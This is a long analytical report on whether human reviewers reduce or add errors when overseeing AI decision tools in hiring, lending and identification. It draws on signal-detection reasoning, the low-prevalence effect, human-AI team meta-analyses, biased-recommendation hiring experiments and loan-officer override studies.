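| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1,030 | 178 | 142 |

All three underwriters reduce errors when the system is poor, but add them when it is wrong only 1% of the time. To reduce errors in the latter case, even the perceptive underwriter would have to override much less readily, rejecting only about one correct output in a thousand. In 10,000 cases, she would then catch about 28 of the system's 100 errors and add about 10, leaving about 82. An underwriter with a d′ of 1.53 would reduce the total by less than one error in 10,000 cases, even with the best possible criterion.

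So a bank that buys a better model can't assume that its old oversight still works. An underwriter whose checks reduced errors last year may now be adding them, even though she works the same way.

To avoid this, an underwriter could check only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest a tool that sets aside hiring evaluations that are obviously fair and leaves the rest to a person. Suppose the bank with 500 errors can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 300 of them. The threshold in that group is only 2.3. An underwriter with an H of 60% and an F of 10% would catch 180 errors and add 70, reducing the bank's total from 500 to 390. This assumes that she judges doubtful cases as well as ordinary ones, which may be optimistic. She would also miss the 200 errors outside the group.

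The table also does not account for changes in how people behave when errors are rare. Psychologists have found that people searching for something are much more likely to miss it if it seldom appears, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier experiments that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. Radiologists and airport security officers show a pattern similar to that of novices.

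Most of this research attributes the misses to a shift in the criterion, with little change in sensitivity (d′). People who rarely find a target start to demand more evidence before they report one. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, this is partly sensible, because the best criterion becomes stricter as the errors people are checking for become rarer. But it is dangerous if missing an error means that police arrest the wrong man.

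Remedies often just shift the criterion back. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together. Only mixing in short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Placing known errors in an overseer's normal work rests on a similar idea, so an organisation that does this needs to track the false-alarm rate (F) as well as the hit rate (H).

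*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

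If that is also true of overseers, many misses are failures of self-control, and shorter sessions might help more than warnings. But the study relied on people's own reports of their attention, and searching for a T is very different from reading a mortgage file. Comparing faces is closer to the tasks in this research than judging CVs or credit scores is, so the research probably applies best to the police officer.

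Adding more checkers doesn't always reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers combined the answers by majority vote, the miss rate rose as the number of votes increased from one to three, five and seven. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

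Under the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification, a match can be acted on only if both people confirm it. If each officer rejected 60% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones, and they judged independently, together they would reject 84% of wrong matches and 19% of correct ones. That is a good trade-off if a false match is much worse than a lost lead. The second officer adds little, however, if both tend to miss the same wrong matches.

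### What experiments with people and AI have found

The break-even condition shows what could happen, but not how people perform. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the evidence, combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. This gave 370 comparisons, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

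People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most overseers do.

A credit-scoring tool can improve underwriters' decisions even if those decisions remain less accurate than the tool's own. A bank that compares its underwriters' decisions with and without the score may find that the score helps them. To learn whether human oversight reduces errors, the bank has to compare the decisions underwriters make using the score with those the system would have made alone.

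When people were better than the AI at the task, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. In one task, people looked for fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, barely better than guessing. Together they reached 69%, so for every 100 reviews people added four more errors than they removed. In another task, people classified images of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

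This is awkward for the law, because organisations often buy a system because they think it is more accurate than their staff. But the average doesn't show that oversight fails in general. Results varied greatly between experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and the AI systems are now old. Performance measures such as accuracy also capture little of the rare, severe harms that are a large part of the reason for requiring oversight.

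Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It falls to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 review is probably the closer match for an ordinary credit score.

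The older experiments can be read more hopefully. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had 30 trials in a single session, with no practice or feedback. Participants received the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74.

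Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, although the uncertainty range included zero. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

Feedback could help overseers recognise the system's mistakes but also make them more reluctant to act on those mistakes. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments, including one on matching unfamiliar faces, in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. Being told "correct" after hundreds of cases without a target teaches people that targets are rare.

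Many overseers get very little feedback on whether their decisions were right. An underwriter eventually learns which borrowers she approved stopped paying, but she rarely finds out whether the applicants she refused would have paid.

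## Do recruiters correct biased AI recommendations?

Recruiters get little feedback too, because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Bias is also harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, because if a tool ranks a white applicant above an equally good black applicant, nothing in either CV proves the ranking wrong.

In two large experiments, researchers tested whether people correct this kind of bias, and the results seem to conflict. Members of the public came close to copying the biased advice, while professionals mostly ignored it. The human check did not remove the bias in either experiment.

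### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington ran the first of these experiments, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online and paid a fixed $8.65 each. Each participant filled four vacancies, either in well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner or in low-paid ones such as housekeeper and usher.

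For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and the other two both black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. To make the CVs comparable, they had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, asked 40 people to rate them and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then added names and club memberships that signalled each candidate's race.

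Participants filled the first vacancy without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The severely biased AI recommended every candidate from one racial group and nobody from the other. The moderately biased AI preferred white candidates at the same rates as three real language models had, or reversed those rates to prefer the other group. The researchers set the recommendations in advance, so no model read the CVs during the experiment.

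Participants had three interviews to give and two candidates from each group, so they had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows the predicted chance that they favoured the white candidates.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
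| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant preference for either group. With moderately biased advice, they followed the AI almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Participants resisted severely biased advice a little. They favoured the same group as the AI, but about ten percentage points less often for well-paid jobs and about 15 points less often for low-paid ones.

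Participants who favoured white men still gave one of the three interview places to someone else, so the 90% figure is not white men's share of interviews. Without AI, each qualified candidate for a well-paid job had roughly a 75% chance of an interview. When the AI was severely biased towards white candidates, a white man's chance rose to about 95% and an equally qualified non-white man's fell to about 55%.

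A participant who followed the AI always ended up with three qualified candidates. A manager would therefore have found nothing to correct in any single decision, and could have seen the discrimination only by looking at the decisions together.

The researchers also removed about a third of the original 2,300 trials, leaving 1,526. In about 15% of the original trials, participants chose the unqualified candidate, which suggests that many read the CVs hastily. Another 429 trials were removed because the researchers had set some of the neutral and moderate recommendations at the wrong rates. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a shift from 49% to 90%.

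Biased recommendations strongly influenced even participants who thought the AI's advice was poor. After making their choices, participants rated the quality and importance of the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, those who rated its advice as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

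Participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant resisted one kind of bias. When the AI followed the usual stereotype, recommending white men for well-paid jobs and non-white men for low-paid ones, their choices moved by only about 4 points on average. When it reversed the stereotype, their choices moved by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may find a familiar bias easier to notice. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the finding is tentative and needs further research. But it suggests that training recruiters only to be sceptical of AI could leave them open to biases they don't expect.

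### The implicit association test

The researchers also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. Someone who sorts faster when white faces and high-status words share a key is scored as associating the two. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the test before or after choosing candidates.

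The paper's abstract reports that taking the test first can increase the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. This figure is a trend rather than an established effect. The effect of task order differed significantly between well-paid and low-paid jobs (p = .006), but none of the follow-up comparisons between individual groups was significant.

The trend also varied by race. For well-paid jobs, people who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour black or Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the main change was in low-paid jobs, where the preference for them fell by about 13%.

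Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with AI. The significant interaction was between task order and job type, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased recommendation. Participants' test scores didn't help predict their decisions either. An employer would need better evidence before using this test to prepare recruiters for oversight.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

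For its experiment, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first found applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, and got 61 sums right on average. They also decided how much to repay on a loan. They would receive 100 points, turn them into 300 and return any amount from 0 to 300. On average, they chose to return 108 points.

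The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The discriminatory models used the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation. The fair models left out gender and nationality. In both hiring and lending, the discriminatory models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

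Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the discriminatory one. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant, with plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic affected it. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant did more sums or repaid more of the loan.

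The recruiters followed the AI only weakly. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

The table shows how well the professionals' chosen applicants performed, and how well their choices would have performed if they had always followed the AI.

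| | Hiring: correct sums | Lending: points repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Fair AI, professionals' choices | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Fair AI, following every recommendation | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Discriminatory AI, professionals' choices | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Discriminatory AI, following every recommendation | 64.8 | 119.8 |

Professionals without AI picked applicants no better than chance, and having the AI did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by following its recommendations. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, though, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants.

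The discriminatory AI still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither men nor women, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Advice that people mostly ignore can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and the AI always recommends the man. Without the AI they would choose the man 480 times, and with it they choose him 530 times, so 50 women lose a job because of its advice. The recruiters still reject the advice in 47% of cases, and an employer that looked only at this override rate might conclude that they were very independent.

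The German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and the Italians Italian ones, and these preferences affected their choices with or without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues tested a theory that even a fair AI could make such prejudice more effective. For example, a manager might hire the man unless the woman is at least two points better. If she is one point better and the AI reports this accurately, the man gets the job. Without the AI, the manager might overestimate her lead as three points and hire her. In the experiment, personal preferences had about the same influence in all three groups, so the fair AI did not seem to have this effect.

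In the lending half, bankers without AI did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, but they gave more weight to income, which the human resources staff in the hiring half ignored. The bankers also reported relying on the AI less than the human resources staff did, and they thought it less fair and less accurate.

But the loan game was not much like real lending. Every borrower could afford to repay, so the bankers had to guess who would be generous rather than who would run out of money. An underwriter with a payment history and a score from a model trained on thousands of past loans has better reasons both to trust the score and to question it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how advice can spread discrimination than of how well underwriters catch wrong credit scores.

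### Company interests and fairness

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals and held group discussions with them. Most were positive about using AI at work, especially for analysing data. They were less willing to let it guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge softer qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, although the experiment gave little support for this.

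The participants distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. But they saw their role as representing the employer, and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer's interests first.

In the experiment, the discriminatory AI was also the more profitable one to follow. This is a serious problem for oversight because it gave a loyal employee a reason to accept the AI's advice.

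The professionals also asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. They worried that, without feedback on their own performance or the AI's, they could not tell whether the final decisions had been right. The Joint Research Centre's summary of the project, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own possible biases.

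Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are among recruiters and bankers, but their request for guidance is reasonable. An instruction such as "override the tool if it is unfair" doesn't help a recruiter who can't see the unfairness in a single pair of CVs. She could act on a more specific instruction, such as to ignore the ranking whenever it has marked someone down for a career break.

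### Why the results differ

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias in a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The Washington experiment looks like automation bias, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
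|---|---|---|
| Participants | Members of the public in the US | HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany |
| Stakes | Fixed fee | Fee plus a bonus that depended on the chosen applicant |
| Information about applicants | CVs, with four minutes for each vacancy | Six characteristics |
| Information about the AI | No warning of bias | Its preferences, the reasons for each grade and whether it could discriminate |
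| Differences between applicants | Race, but not quality | Several characteristics, and real differences in performance |

The differences between applicants probably matter most. If someone has about a minute to read each of four equally good CVs, the AI's recommendation is an easy way to break the tie. The professionals in Italy and Germany could see that one applicant had a better interview score or a higher level of education, and the researchers had just asked them which characteristics they preferred. They therefore had their own reasons for choosing someone, which left less room for the AI to influence them.

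The warning about discrimination is a weaker explanation. The researchers told one group that its AI was fair and that relying on it would avoid discrimination, but this group followed its AI just as rarely as the group that was warned.

The bonus doesn't easily explain why the professionals ignored the AI either, since following it would have earned them more. They got no feedback during the task that could have taught them this, and only a few euros were at stake. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but that doesn't help much if they can't tell which advice is good.

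Professional recruiters may have been more willing to reject advice because they were more confident in their own judgement. But the task gave them little chance to use their hiring skills, because they had to guess how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes. In the Washington experiment, hiring experience did not help to predict people's choices, although most participants had little of it.

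Some of the professionals may also have paid little attention. Someone who clicks through the pairs without much thought will reject about half of the AI's recommendations, which looks the same as aversion in the totals. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the professionals' choices did follow their stated preferences to some extent.

Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. If the differences between applicants are the main cause, recruiters should be most easily influenced when they sort many similar CVs in a hurry, and less so when they choose between two finalists they have met. This would be unfortunate, because ranking tools reject the most people during the early sorting.

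### Explanations that hide the reason

Providers often try to help overseers by explaining the AI's recommendations. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested this approach in a simulated hiring task with 294 online participants. Participants chose one candidate from each of 60 pairs, the first 20 without AI, the next 20 with AI recommendations and the last 20 without AI. They saw a photograph of each candidate and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

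When a pair contained a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others, regardless of who had the better scores. Half of the groups also saw a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. For example, participants might read that the AI would have recommended Candidate B if her education score had been higher.

Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates had comparable qualifications. The explanations did not significantly change this rate or how much people trusted the AI. Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned systematic bias when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional, so a few more may have noticed bias without writing it down.

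The explanations could hardly have revealed the bias, because the AI chose by gender and then always cited a real gap between the candidates' scores. For example, a participant who checked an explanation would have found that Candidate B did have a lower education score. To discover the real reason, she would have had to compare recommendations across many pairs and notice that the AI always recommended the same gender.

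Real explanation tools are usually less misleading than this, because they are at least meant to describe how the model works. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, plus and minus signs showed that being a woman had lowered someone's grade, but the professionals still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

The AI also seemed to affect people's choices after it was removed. In the last 20 pairs, participants who had seen no explanations moved towards the gender that the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations moved in the opposite direction. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked people into rejecting the AI's preferences, perhaps without realising it.

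This reversal is surprising, and it rests on only 130 participants, about 30 in each group, because the analysis included only people who had seen pairs with equal total scores both before and after the AI. It needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even if it is real, it isn't a success for explanations, because a recruiter who starts favouring women after seeing a tool favour men is still not judging applicants on their merits.

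### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Experiments like these can't show what happens to a company when its managers reject a tool's advice. The best evidence from real workplaces is older than today's AI systems. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they preferred.

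The test itself seemed useful. People hired after a firm introduced it stayed in the job about 25% longer. This mattered to these firms because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often 445 managers went against the scores. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant while leaving a yellow or green one unhired. They adjusted the count for each manager's mix of applicants. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

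When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people she hired stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with the hires of other managers at the same location. If managers made exceptions because they had noticed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

The researchers also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but hired later. Among these, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but this difference was too uncertain to mean much. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

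The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined an offer would therefore look as if she had overruled the test. The pattern held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen. That makes declined offers a less plausible explanation for the pattern but doesn't rule them out.

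The result fits the earlier point that overriding a fairly accurate system can easily add more errors than it removes. It doesn't show that every exception was a mistake or that firms should ban exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's own judgement may be worth more in hiring for skilled and complex jobs. The managers in the study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

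The study also did not measure whether the test was fair. If the test gave one ethnic group unjustifiably low scores, a manager who hired more people from that group would have been correcting the bias, but figures on how long people stayed in the job might not have shown this.

### When AI shapes the information

Recruiters now use language models for much more than scoring applicants. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). The interviews covered tools from ChatGPT to systems that analyse recorded job interviews.

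The recruiters believed they kept the final say, but many used AI to write job requirements, draw up criteria for judging interviews or summarise what a candidate had said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it had shaped the information recruiters relied on before they made any decision.

Relying on AI-written summaries and criteria is a different problem from following a biased recommendation. Suppose an AI summary of an interview leaves out the applicant's account of rescuing a failing project. The recruiter reads the summary, compares it with criteria that the AI also wrote, and rejects the applicant. Because she made the decision herself and overrode nothing, measuring her overrides would not reveal the error. She could catch it only by going back to the recording.

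Many of the recruiters had little choice about using these tools, either because their managers insisted or because they felt they needed AI to keep up with applicants who were using it. They reported only small gains in efficiency. The researchers saw signs that recruiters were losing skills, particularly junior recruiters, who may never learn to write good criteria or assess an interview without help. Some recruiters had stopped trusting written applications because so many applicants used AI, and relied more on their general impression of a person. That could bring back the bias that many employers bought these tools to reduce.

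These findings come from interviews with recruiters, not from observing their decisions. The researchers contacted 560 people to find 19 of the participants, and those who agreed may not be typical. Interviews are good for learning how people use a tool, but they can't measure how often the AI's summaries were wrong or how many bad decisions resulted.

Researchers would need to run experiments in real hiring to measure that. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, recommends comparing at least four arrangements: a person working alone, a person who sees the AI's prediction, a person who also sees the evidence behind it, and a system that passes uncertain cases to a person or requests more information. Researchers would record how often people corrected the AI, how long they took and how serious the remaining errors were.

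The review also describes a randomised trial in which an AI voice system interviewed job applicants while human recruiters still evaluated them and decided whom to hire. The researchers tracked the applicants' job offers, retention and productivity. Such a trial can show whether AI interviews find good workers, but not whether recruiters would notice if the AI treated some applicants unfairly.

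## What does a human reviewer add to a credit score?

A bank can check its underwriters' judgement more easily than an employer can check its recruiters', because it can see whether the borrowers they approve repay. Several lenders have let researchers study what happens when loan officers depart from a model's output. The officers helped most when they had information the model lacked, and they tended to do badly when a case was complicated but they had no extra information.

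### From score to decision

A lender turns scores into decisions by setting cut-offs. Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 1,000, approves everyone above 700, refuses everyone below 500 and sends the rest to an underwriter. If 1,500 of 10,000 applicants fall in the middle band, underwriters read those files. The other 8,500 decisions depend on where the bank's managers put the two cut-offs.

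*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process that German banks use for consumer loans. The bank combines its own data, such as income and account transactions, with a score from a credit agency. Its system then shows the front-desk adviser a traffic light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the bank should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system.

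HIIG, the Berlin research institute that led the study, reports in its summary *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) that advisers have no authority to decide clear cases, where the light is green or red, unless someone needs an exceptional solution.

Referring the yellow cases makes sense because a reviewer helps more where the system is wrong more often. But it only helps with errors that leave the score in the yellow range. The woman in the mortgage case has somebody else's debt on her record. If the debt lowers her score from 750 to 640, an underwriter will read her file and may find the letter that proves the mistake. If it lowers her score to 430, the bank refuses her automatically and nobody opens the file. The worst data errors can therefore be the least likely to reach a person, unless the bank also has someone read a sample of its clear refusals.

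### What the underwriter knows

One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment and would start receiving his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system could not represent this and treated him as having no income. Another bank employee remembered parents on parental leave who got a home loan only because a colleague agreed to process the application by hand.

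The data in these cases could be accurate and still be misleading. Many online forms make this worse because they have no free-text field where applicants can explain their circumstances. An adviser in a branch can notice the problem and start a manual process, but someone who applies through an app may never speak to anyone. Züger and colleagues warn that the applicant could then be the only person who can catch the error, although she may not know which data matter.

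Experience can also mislead. One adviser described credit staff who turned down a customer with sound finances because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. The bank's records of all its loans to that sector would be much better evidence of the risk than one remembered default.

### What only the bank can see

Suppose a system refuses 6% of full-time workers but 12% of part-time workers with the same incomes and payment records. An underwriter who looks at 20 part-time applicants would find about two refusals, when about one would be expected at the full-time rate, and that difference could easily be chance. A bank that looks at 1,000 would find about 120 refusals instead of 60, which chance would almost never produce.

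Checking totals won't help the woman refused credit over somebody else's debt, because one wrong refusal in 10,000 barely changes any average. A bank needs to check both individual decisions and totals because the two checks catch different errors.

| Error | Reviewing one file | Monitoring all the loans |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant's record includes another person's debt | Can catch it, if the file reaches a reviewer and contains proof | Almost invisible |
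| The system treats severance pay as no income | Can catch it, if the reviewer learns about the payment | Visible only if it affects many people and the bank records the reason |
| The system refuses part-time workers twice as often | Each refusal can look reasonable | Visible in refusal rates |
| The model becomes less accurate when the economy changes | Hard to notice | Visible as more borrowers stop paying |
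| Underwriters avoid a whole sector after one default | Looks like caution | Visible if the bank records who overrode the system and why |

Monitoring is also incomplete, because default figures don't cover the applicants a lender refused. To find out how many of them would have repaid, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

### What influences reviewers

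Züger and colleagues based their account on a roundtable with 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, lawyers and representatives of the credit agency SCHUFA and Germany's financial supervisor. The researchers mapped who does what in lending and found seven staff-related and seven technology-related factors that affect the quality of decisions, besides outside pressures such as labour shortages.

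Several of these factors have little to do with skill. An analyst whose bonus depends on the volume of loans may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. If a bank punishes individual mistakes harshly, its staff may be less willing to depart from the system's rating, because a bad loan is easier to defend when the system rated it favorably. It also matters whether colleagues can discuss the system's weaknesses openly.

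Some staff had a poor understanding of their own tools. The systems followed fixed rules that managers had chosen, and did not use machine learning. Yet some employees who worked closely with them called them AI, and even some experts involved in lending greatly overestimated what the systems could do. HIIG warns that such misunderstandings can lead people to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. It recommends regular training on how the systems work and where they fail. Züger and colleagues also suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep everyone informed about it.

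The study can't show which of the 14 factors matters most, because the researchers did not measure the quality of any decisions. Many of the people who praised human experience were describing their own profession. The findings may not apply to banks that use machine learning, because a model's errors can be harder to predict than those of a written rule. Systems that only apply rules written by people may not count as AI under the AI Act, although data protection law still covers them.

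### Experiments with loan officers

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) measured what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. They studied 428 firms that sold goods to other businesses on credit. A neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the firms had an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit, and were told to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other firms saw no change.

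The firms with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in this group than in the control group. The debts in their portfolios also became less likely to go to a collection agency.

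Almost all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. For customers with many competing suppliers, it made late payment worse. The firms may have accepted that risk to win business, since their orders grew much more than the control group's.

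The experiment compared lenders with more and less discretion, so it can't show how the model would have done alone. Even before the slider, the credit firms gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. Suppliers deal with their customers regularly and may visit their premises, so they have more private information about them than most underwriters have about a consumer. Two months is a short time to judge credit. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The journal version, *Machine plus man* (2020), reports the same overall improvement.

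A Chinese company that lends to small businesses let AI make all its lending decisions from 2021, but brought back loan officers in mid-2023 because a cap on interest rates had caused the AI to reject too many applicants. An officer now reads the AI's report, spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 18,500 of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

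The officers lent more money than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. Their terms were more profitable than the AI's on 52% of the loans. But their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a small number of loans did very badly.

This doesn't tell us whether the officers were right to overrule the AI's refusals. The AI suggests an amount and an interest rate even when it recommends refusing a loan, and the researchers estimated what the company would have earned by lending on those terms. If the company had followed the AI's recommendations, it would not have made those loans. The data also leave out everyone the officers rejected.

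The study is more useful for showing when officers did better or worse. They added more value when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as a borrower's relationship with suppliers, help from family or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were assessing someone who had loans elsewhere or worked in an unfamiliar industry. They also did worse at the busiest times of day, in the half hour before dinner, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. These are correlations, but they fit what the German interviewees said about incentives.

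In July 2024 the company started to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated its officers. After that, private information became more valuable, and the harm from personal ties and targets mostly shrank. But complexity and tiredness did more damage than before, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on the riskier and more complex ones.

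This is a problem for banks that send their difficult files to people. Some files are difficult because they contain many conflicting figures, which a good model will probably weigh better than an underwriter can. Others are difficult because something important is missing, and then a person who can phone the applicant has the advantage. A yellow light doesn't show which kind of file it is. A bank might do better to refer applications that show signs of missing information, such as a salary that has suddenly stopped, even if their scores are far from the cut-off.

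### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

Explanations may help reviewers find the right cases to override. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested this in a field experiment on loan evaluations with an already very accurate algorithm. They varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation, as Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

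Evaluators who saw the factors behind the algorithm's recommendations chose better when to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. They could spot cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another, and overriding those recommendations often improved the decision. Evaluators working with the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but their decisions got worse when they disagreed with it too often.

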